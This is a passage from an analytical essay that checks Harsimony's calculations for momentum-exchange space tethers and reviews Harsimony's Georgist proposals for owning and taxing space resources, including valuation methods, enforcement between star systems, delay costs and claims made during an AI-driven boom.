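Harsimony also concludes that tethers are only practical once there is a large space industry. They need tens to hundreds of launches before the first boost, which makes little sense if only a few ships a year go beyond low orbit.

### Checking the savings

Harsimony claims that a tether can cut a Starship's fuel by a factor of 8.83, but the example given supports a factor of about 3.9. In that example, a booster lifts the ship to 1.5 km/s, the ship adds 4 km/s to reach the tether, and the tether releases it at 9.5 km/s. The ship burns 385 tonnes, and Harsimony divides 3,400 tonnes by this to get 8.83. But 3,400 tonnes is roughly the booster's fuel load, and the booster flies with or without a tether. Without the tether, the ship would have to add 8 km/s itself, which takes about 1,510 tonnes, or about 3.9 times as much fuel as it burns with the tether.

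That figure leaves out the fuel needed to launch the tether. A tether for this speed would weigh about 1,930 tonnes. Spread over 100 trips, the fuel to launch it would add nearly 200 tonnes per trip, which reduces the saving to a factor of 2.6. But the ship would weigh about a third as much when it left the booster, so engineers could also build a smaller booster.

In the Moon example, a tether near Earth can help only with leaving Earth orbit, which takes about 3.1 km/s of the delta-v. The rest is for slowing down and landing, and a ship that leaves faster than necessary has to brake harder when it arrives. The ship must therefore carry about 195 tonnes of fuel for the landing, which nearly doubles its weight when the tether throws it. A glass tether for this trip would have a tip speed of 1.56 km/s and weigh about 2,000 tonnes.

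On the other hand, Harsimony's accounting understates what the tether saves because it adds fuel in orbit to fuel burnt on the way up, counting a tonne of each equally. By Harsimony's own figures, a rocket burns about ten tonnes of fuel to deliver one tonne to orbit, so it is fairer to compare the mass delivered to orbit. Without a tether, each trip to the Moon needs 713 tonnes of fuel in orbit. With one, it needs 195 tonnes of fuel plus a hundredth of the tether's mass, or 215 tonnes in all.

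The tether cuts deliveries by a factor of 3.3, better than the 2.4 in Harsimony's example. But the tether's share is now only 20 tonnes per trip, so making the tether last ten times longer would save just 18 more tonnes. To get the tenfold saving in the table, people would need a second tether at the Moon to do the braking. Harsimony expects tethers to become practical there before they do around Earth, since the Moon has weaker gravity and almost no air.

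The figures for Mars probably overstate the tether's advantage, because 9.31 km/s is about what a ship needs if its engines do all the braking. A ship that slows down in the Martian atmosphere needs roughly half as much delta-v and much less than half the fuel.

### Catching the ship

Readers of the essay raised several engineering problems that the formulas leave out. Spacecraft normally dock slowly and gently, but a tether has to make a strong connection almost at once. If the cable is 100 km long from hub to tip and the tip moves at 1.56 km/s, the tip accelerates away from the ship at about 2.5 times Earth's gravity. One second after they meet, the two are about 12 metres apart, and after ten seconds more than a kilometre.

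Harsimony agreed that catching is a key challenge and did not claim to have solved it. A rocket that misses would use up some fuel but could land and try again. Hitting the cable would be much worse. Another reader suggested starting with cheap, heavy cargo such as tanks of fuel, and keeping crews on ordinary rockets.

A reader of Splitting Infinity preferred tethers that do not rotate, because ships can meet them more easily. These tethers give a smaller boost and need a large counterweight, but a space station could serve as one. ToughSF describes a non-rotating tether with its hub 2,000 km up and its lower end at 200 km. The lower end moves 2.4 km/s slower than a satellite at that height, so a rocket needs that much less speed to reach it. The cable would be more than 3,600 km long.

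### Vibration and debris

When a ship hooks on, a wave of tension runs along the cable and sets it vibrating. Harsimony admitted skipping over this and guessed that the vibration would not increase the force along the cable, but it probably would. A load that arrives suddenly can briefly put about twice as much force on an elastic cable as the same load at rest, which would use up the whole safety factor of 2. Releasing line through a brake could soften the jolt, but it would add machinery at the tip.

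Harsimony also relies on the safety factor to deal with tiny meteoroids, and wants a tether to survive losing 10 to 50% of its fibres. A cable that has lost half its fibres has no margin left for vibration. Lower orbits have less debris but more air, which slows the tether down. Sunlight and stray oxygen atoms also attack the glue that usually holds fibres together, so Harsimony suggests using separate parallel strands without glue and replacing damaged ones. Harsimony calculates that a falling 10,000-tonne tether would break up in the atmosphere and do very little damage on the ground.

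### Restoring lost momentum

Several readers asked what happens to the tether after a boost. It slows down, because the ship's extra momentum comes from it. In the Starship example, the 1,930-tonne tether would lose about 0.4 km/s each time. Starting from a circular orbit about 700 km up, that loss would put the lowest point of its new orbit inside the Earth. The tether and its ballast would together have to weigh nearly 6,000 tonnes just to keep the hub out of the atmosphere. Harsimony says elsewhere in the essay that a tether needs 10 to 100 times the mass of its payload for this reason, but most of the tethers in the examples are lighter than that. Ballast is easier to supply than cable because it can be rock or old rocket parts and does not wear out.

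Electric thrusters could restore a tether's speed. They push very weakly but use little propellant, and the tether can regain speed slowly. One reader calculated that catching a 1,000-tonne object every two weeks would take 10,000 of SpaceX's Starlink thrusters and 14 hectares of solar panels. That system could restore the speed lost in one of the corrected Moon boosts in about eight days, using 40 to 50 tonnes of propellant.

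Harsimony thought thrusters might be too slow and expensive, and preferred to push the tether back up by catching material falling from the Moon. This would require regular lunar shipments, another reason Harsimony gives for waiting. The reader's numbers suggest thrusters would be good enough for a tether's first few years, when a boost every week or so would probably meet demand.

The eight-day recovery time limits launch frequency much more than the tether's rotation does, since a 100 km arm would turn about once every seven minutes. Harsimony replied to a reader that the rate of rotation limits how often a tether can throw something, and that a shorter tether turns faster but leaves less time to dock.

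### Has anyone reused a Starship?

When Harsimony wrote the essay, SpaceX had not yet reused a Starship, and Harsimony concluded that nobody should build a tether soon. SpaceX has since reused two Starship boosters, according to *Qué hará Elon Musk con el cohete reutilizable Starship tras su regreso* (Ingrassia, 2026). It has not yet reused an upper stage, the ship that would ride a tether.

In November 2026, the arms of SpaceX's launch tower caught a Starship upper stage returning from orbit for the first time (ABC News, *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit, caught by launch pad arms*, 2026). Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said it could probably fly again after a few weeks of work, Ingrassia reports. But SpaceX will put it on display instead (Wall, *SpaceX will retire 1st Starship upper stage ever caught by 'chopsticks'*, 2026). The booster from the same flight was lost, so SpaceX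 has still not recovered both stages from one launch.

Fast, routine reuse is harder than a single second flight. In July, *Starship's Heat Shield Looked Great After Flight 13* (Lapointe, 2026) quoted the former NASA engineer Dan Rasky, who called the current heat shield "a dead-end for all missions that require full and rapid reusability". SpaceX reported that the shield appeared to work well in November, but only repeated flights of the same ship can show whether it can be reused quickly and routinely.

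Smith (2026) notes in *SpaceX Catches a Starship* that SpaceX also has yet to refuel a ship in orbit with its very cold propellants. Refuelling is the main alternative to a tether. If each tanker can deliver 100 tonnes, a ship bound for the Moon needs about seven tankers without a tether and two with one. After five or six trips, a tether would have saved a mass equal to its own, including its thrusters and their solar panels.

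That is much sooner than Harsimony's pessimism about timing suggests, but it excludes the cost of designing, making and running the system. At Harsimony's hoped-for launch price of $100/kg, the tether would save about $47 million per trip. At $10/kg it would save less than $5 million, and its developers would need far more customers to recover their costs. One reader doubted that those customers would appear soon, since most launch buyers want satellites in orbit. Harsimony conceded that a tether cannot help a satellite reach low orbit, and said its real value is for trips to the Moon and beyond.

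## Who should own and tax the resources of space

If lunar catapults and space tethers ever work, people will want to own the places they reach. Harsimony's plan for dividing those places up comes from Henry George, an American economist who published *Progress and Poverty* in 1879. George observed that people did not make some of the things they value, such as building sites and minerals. In space, this "economic land" would also include orbits and sunlight. Georgism is the doctrine that the public should tax and share the value of economic land, while people keep whatever they make themselves.

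Suppose two neighbouring plots would each rent for $10,000 a year if empty, but one has a workshop on it and the other sits idle. Under an 80% tax on the rent of the bare land, each owner owes $8,000, so building on the land does not raise the tax. The tax also makes land less attractive to hoard. At an interest rate of 5%, a plot that earns $10,000 a year sells for about $200,000. If the owner keeps only $2,000 of the rent, the price falls to about $40,000.

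Harsimony first applied this to space in *Georgism in Space*, a short and partly joking post from September 2022. A revised version, *Georgism... In Space!*, followed in October. Harsimony later wrote a longer essay, *Adapting Land Value Taxation to Space*, for the Space Futures Initiative.

The longer essay starts from a dilemma about property rights. A company has little reason to build a mine if somebody else can take it over, but if rights are secure and cost nothing to keep, people will rush to claim huge areas and leave them empty until their neighbours make them valuable. Harsimony would grant secure ownership and charge rent for it. Speculators could still hold most claims beyond Earth for nothing at first, because the claims would have no rental value, but they would know that this tax would take most of any later gain.

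### What people would pay for

| Resource | Charge |
|---|---|
| Energy from a source that runs down | A one-off fee for each unit extracted |
| Matter | Rent, set by the elements it contains |
| Plots on planets and in popular regions of space | Rent for the bare site |
| Orbits and radio spectrum | Regular auctions of the right to use them |
| Space debris | Heavy fines, which help to pay for cleaning up |

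A company that drew power from a rotating black hole, for example, would pay a fee per unit. Such a fee is harder to apply to starlight, which is lost if nobody collects it. In the October version, Harsimony suggested that governments might subsidise collectors for this reason. But collectors already benefit from the energy they catch, and catching it doesn't help anyone else, so the argument supports charging no fee and paying no subsidy. Once collectors begin to shade one another, unshaded positions become scarce. The longer essay leaves out the subsidy and proposes "sun rights" to stop people from blocking an owner's light.

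Atoms can be reused, so Harsimony treats matter as something the user borrows from everyone else. The rent must depend on the elements, not their arrangement. Graphite and carbon fibre are both carbon, and a higher tax on carbon fibre would only discourage people from making it. If people learn to turn one element into another cheaply, taxes that differ between elements will cause the same problem. Harsimony suggests that a single tax on mass and energy together may be simpler, and officials could estimate it from far away.

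A flat tax per kilogram would be a bad tax until matter can be cheaply converted into energy, because it would charge the same for a tonne of lunar dust as for a tonne of platinum. By Einstein's equation, a kilogram of anything is equivalent to 25 billion kWh, but the fusion that powers the Sun releases less than 1% of this, and only from light elements.

To show what the tax revenue is for, Harsimony imagines a government at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, that wants to build a giant magnetic ring to mine material from a star. The ring costs too much for private investors, and thieves might steal the parts during construction, so the state has to pay. Unlike a tax on wages or factories, a tax on sites would not discourage the work that the project needs. If the ring made nearby sites more valuable, their owners would also pay more tax, which would cover part of the cost.

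The government could also borrow against those future receipts, which is how Harsimony would finance a settlement on Mars. Harsimony wants governments to spend the money close to where they raise it, so people on the other side of the galaxy wouldn't pay for the ring. Any money left after public projects would go to the population as a citizens' dividend.

### Valuing bare land

The tax depends on what a plot would be worth with nothing on it. Harsimony compares three methods of estimating this. One is to employ professional assessors, as George recommended. Many property assessments on Earth already list land and buildings separately. But sending assessors across the solar system would be expensive, and they would have few sales to compare on a frontier.

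Under a Harberger tax, owners declare what their property is worth, pay tax on that value, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Harsimony says that owners will declare their true valuation if the yearly tax rate equals the chance that a buyer willing to pay that much would appear in a given year.

Suppose a plot is worth $1 million to its owner. In any year there is a 10% chance that somebody would pay $1 million for it, a 12.5% chance that somebody would pay $750,000 and a 7.5% chance that somebody would pay $1.25 million. The owner's expected cost is the tax, plus the average loss (or minus the average gain) from a forced sale:

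| Declared value | Cost at 5% tax | Cost at 10% tax | Cost at 15% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750,000 | $68,750 | $106,250 | $143,750 |
| $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| $1,250,000 | $43,750 | $106,250 | $168,750 |

At a tax rate of 10%, the owner does best by declaring the true value. Declaring $750,000 saves $25,000 in tax but brings a 12.5% chance of losing $250,000 in a sale, which costs $31,250 on average. At 5% the owner does better by overstating the value, and at 15% by understating it. In general, if *q*(*P*) is the chance of a sale at the declared price *P*, *V* is the true value and *t* is the tax rate, the owner maximises *q*(*P*)(*P* − *V*) − *tP*. The derivative is zero at *P* = *V* only when *t* = *q*(*V*).

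This is awkward in space. If a buyer for a remote asteroid turns up about once a century, the rate that leads owners to declare honest values is about 1% a year, which would collect only a small part of the rent. The same rate would be far too low for a busy port. Harsimony worries that owners who might lose their land will not invest in it. They could protect a $9 million mine on a $1 million plot by declaring $10 million, but then nine tenths of the tax would fall on the mine, which George wanted to leave untaxed. Harsimony suggests guaranteeing longer terms of ownership, or letting owners buy their land back at the new price.

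Harsimony's own proposal is a public auction whenever an owner decides to sell, with the land sold separately from the buildings. The winning bid sets the tax. Nobody is forced to sell, and the method suits floating habitats that their owners can tow away. Where buildings cannot move, bids for the land underneath will not reflect its true value. Owners who never sell would also keep their old valuation. If land values rise by 5% a year, land bought for $1 million would be worth about $11 million after 50 years but still be taxed on the original bid.

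### Who could collect the tax

Plots in space move, so in the September post Harsimony wanted the owner of a piece of orbiting space to own its location at all future times. A reader objected that this would require predicting the paths of many bodies that all pull on one another, which people might manage for thousands of years but not millions. Harsimony then proposed defining plots relative to planets, updating the records about once a century and leaving odd cases to local courts. Another reader thought 100 hours was more realistic, because small errors grow exponentially.

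The longer essay avoids most of this difficulty by measuring some plots from Lagrange points, where a spacecraft can keep its position relative to two larger bodies with little fuel. For these plots, the register only has to track the positions of those points. Harsimony notes that heavy construction might shift a point, so governments may want to limit the mass that people add.

A monopoly on transport is a harder problem. If only one company can reach the Moon, nobody else will bid for land there, so the land has no rental value and the company owes no tax, even though it controls the whole Moon. By the time rivals arrive, it may hold the best sites and the only landing pads. Harsimony would let states run transport hubs, charge every user a fee and break up monopolies on vital supplies such as water. That would open the Moon to rivals, but investors who expect the state to take over a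 successful port will be slower to build one.

The law is a more immediate obstacle. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and forbids countries to claim territory there. But somebody has to grant secure ownership of a plot before anyone can tax it, and a government that granted plots on Mars would be acting as its sovereign. Governments could more easily charge for mining, since they already license their own companies. But companies could move to whichever country charged least, so a serious tax would need a new agreement between states.

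Some people oppose any such agreement if it creates private owners. The think tank Common Wealth, in *Star Wars* (2025), defends the treaty as a rare legal basis for common ownership and accuses wealthy countries and corporations of trying to undermine it. Temporary ownership might be a compromise. Rebecca Lowe, in *The value of space activity* (2024), proposes that people compete for temporary plots, pay a market rent and keep all the profit. In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How to allocate space rights?* (2024), she would refund part of the rent for uses that reduce poverty or help conservation, and put the rest into a fund to help more people compete. Unlike Harsimony's dividend, these refunds would require somebody to judge which uses deserve them, and tenants would lobby whoever did.

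The speed of light would complicate taxation between stars, since a message to Alpha Centauri takes more than four years and the reply takes just as long. Harsimony proposes that neighbouring star systems settle their tax balances with each other, so that payments need not cross the galaxy. The LessWrong reader M. Y. Zuo asked how anyone would enforce this. A 100,000-ton ship travelling at half the speed of light carries about as much energy as the impact that killed the dinosaurs released, by the lowest estimates. Zuo argued that a small colony with such a ship could threaten a planet that had far more to lose.

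Harsimony replied that colonies would fear retaliation, that poor ones would receive more in dividends than they paid, and that taxes would buy protection from theft. Rebels who fled their planet to escape retaliation would also give up the land they did not want to pay tax on. Zuo then asked what would stop colonists from staying where they were and not paying. This is the stronger objection, because colonists could refuse to pay without a war. In the longer essay, Harsimony accepts that distance may split tax authorities into smaller local states.

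### How much does delay cost?

Harsimony wants low taxes partly so that people keep looking for new resources. Suppose a survey costs $3 million and has a one in 20 chance of finding a deposit worth $100 million. The expected return is $5 million, so the survey is worthwhile. A tax that took 80% of the deposit's value would cut the expected return to $1 million, which is less than the survey costs, so nobody would look. Taxing land on Earth does not cause this problem, because people have already found the land.

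Harsimony's other reason is that space is expanding, so distant galaxies will become unreachable if people are slow to leave. The Splitting Infinity essay says that even small changes in the growth rate can have "astronomical effects". The philosopher Toby Ord's figures in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) support this in absolute terms. He estimates that a ship leaving today could reach at most about 20 billion galaxies, and that each year of delay loses about three of them.

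Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had earlier counted a different loss, the energy that stars give off while nobody uses it. The local supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, a century of delay would mean the loss of 10²³ potential lives, or more than ten trillion every second.

Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters much more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years wastes less than 1% of their useful life. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord estimates that waiting 10 million years would also put only about 0.2% of the reachable galaxies out of range, while waiting a billion years would put about 20% out of range.

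The proportional loss is the right measure for choosing between speed and safety, because an extra chance of survival is also worth a share of the whole future, so the size of that future cancels out. If a tax delayed departure by 1,000 years, about 3,000 galaxies would be lost, or one part in five million. The tax would be worth it if the revenue raised the chance of survival by more than that. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects a "grand strategy of haste" for the same reason.

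Making ships slightly slower would lose far more galaxies than launching them slightly late. The distance that ships can reach is proportional to their speed, and the number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of that distance. Ships that are 1% slower therefore reach about 3% fewer galaxies, which is the same loss as leaving 150 million years late. Harsimony's energy tax could slow ships down by making fast travel more expensive, so governments should probably exempt the energy that ships use.

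Harsimony also says that faster expansion into space means a larger dividend, which is doubtful for people on Earth. A ship can reach a galaxy and send something back only if the galaxy is within half the maximum distance, and only an eighth of the reachable galaxies are that close. The galaxies now slipping out of range are at the outer edge, so they could never have paid Earth a dividend. Ord adds that all these limits depend on the standard view that the expansion of space will keep accelerating.

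### Should people expand at all?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space makes humanity less likely to survive. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. A country that used weapons to control Earth's orbit could dictate to all the others. Settlements would depend on fragile life support, so their governments might feel they had to control everyone inside.

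Kenneth Roy, a retired engineer who reviewed the book, replies that nuclear weapons need not travel through space to reach their targets, and that colonies might restrain a tyrannical world government. He concedes that one malicious person controlling an asteroid or a starship could devastate Earth, and offers no solution.

The philosopher Émile Torres, writing as Phil Torres in 2018, expected space settlers to evolve into many species with different cultures and values, live in permanent fear of one another, and often go to war. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that defenders of a star system would have a huge advantage. They could destroy anything worth stealing, and raiders could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere. He adds that people will probably diversify on Earth too, where enemies are much closer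 together, and that if humanity stays at home, aliens may take the resources.

These points weaken the case for wars of plunder, but the wars Torres describes begin with fear, and a frightened civilisation might attack a neighbour without wanting its resources. Ćirković also expects people who have moved beyond biology to leave behind the aggression that natural selection produced. Yet in the same paper, he argues that beings who value building spaceships would outcompete beings who value making paperclips and spread their values across the universe. This competition would also be natural selection, and it could favour aggression. If he is right about defence, Harsimony's tax becomes harder to collect, because distant colonies could refuse to pay and would need little of the protection it buys.

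Joseph Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, says the choice between preventing extinction and preventing suffering depends on whether the future is likely to be good overall. Ćirković (2026), in *We the Living*, attacks critics who ask which part of humanity a settlement would save, and compares this to asking whom a lifeboat is for. But that question is reasonable, because a lifeboat has limited seats. It is also reasonable to ask who benefits from space wealth, and Harsimony's answer is the citizens' dividend.

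### AI and the first claims

Harsimony's original motive was partly AI, and the September 2022 post presents taxation as a way to "share space with AI and other minds", including immortal ones. The longer essay emphasizes record-keeping. Billions of people might use trillions of robots, and Harsimony doubts that anyone could afford to track everything those people own and extract. Governments could tax only the largest owners and the most valuable land, or charge miners when they bring goods to a central market. Owners would then have a reason to split their robots among thousands of companies, each too small to tax.

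Researchers at Forethought treat the division of space as urgent in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so the first country or company to build industry in space could become far richer than everyone else without attacking anyone. Like Ćirković, they think star systems are easier to defend than to attack, which could make the first division of the stars permanent.

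The researchers propose limits on claims in space, such as requiring approval from the United Nations. The limits could take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins, or when the space economy reaches 1% the size of Earth's. Missions beyond the solar system would need broad international agreement. The researchers expect major new agreements on space by around 2027, and warn that early rules can last for decades. Harsimony also wants rules before there is much to tax, because early legal systems are hard to change.

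The two proposals could work together. Countries that do not know who will lead in AI have a reason to promise each other a share, since a guaranteed 20% of the wealth is worth more to most of them than a 20% chance of having it all. A citizens' dividend could deliver that share. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to agree, and no one else might be strong enough to tax it. If negotiating a deal delayed the first ships by ten years, about 30 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would move out of reach, by Ord's estimate.
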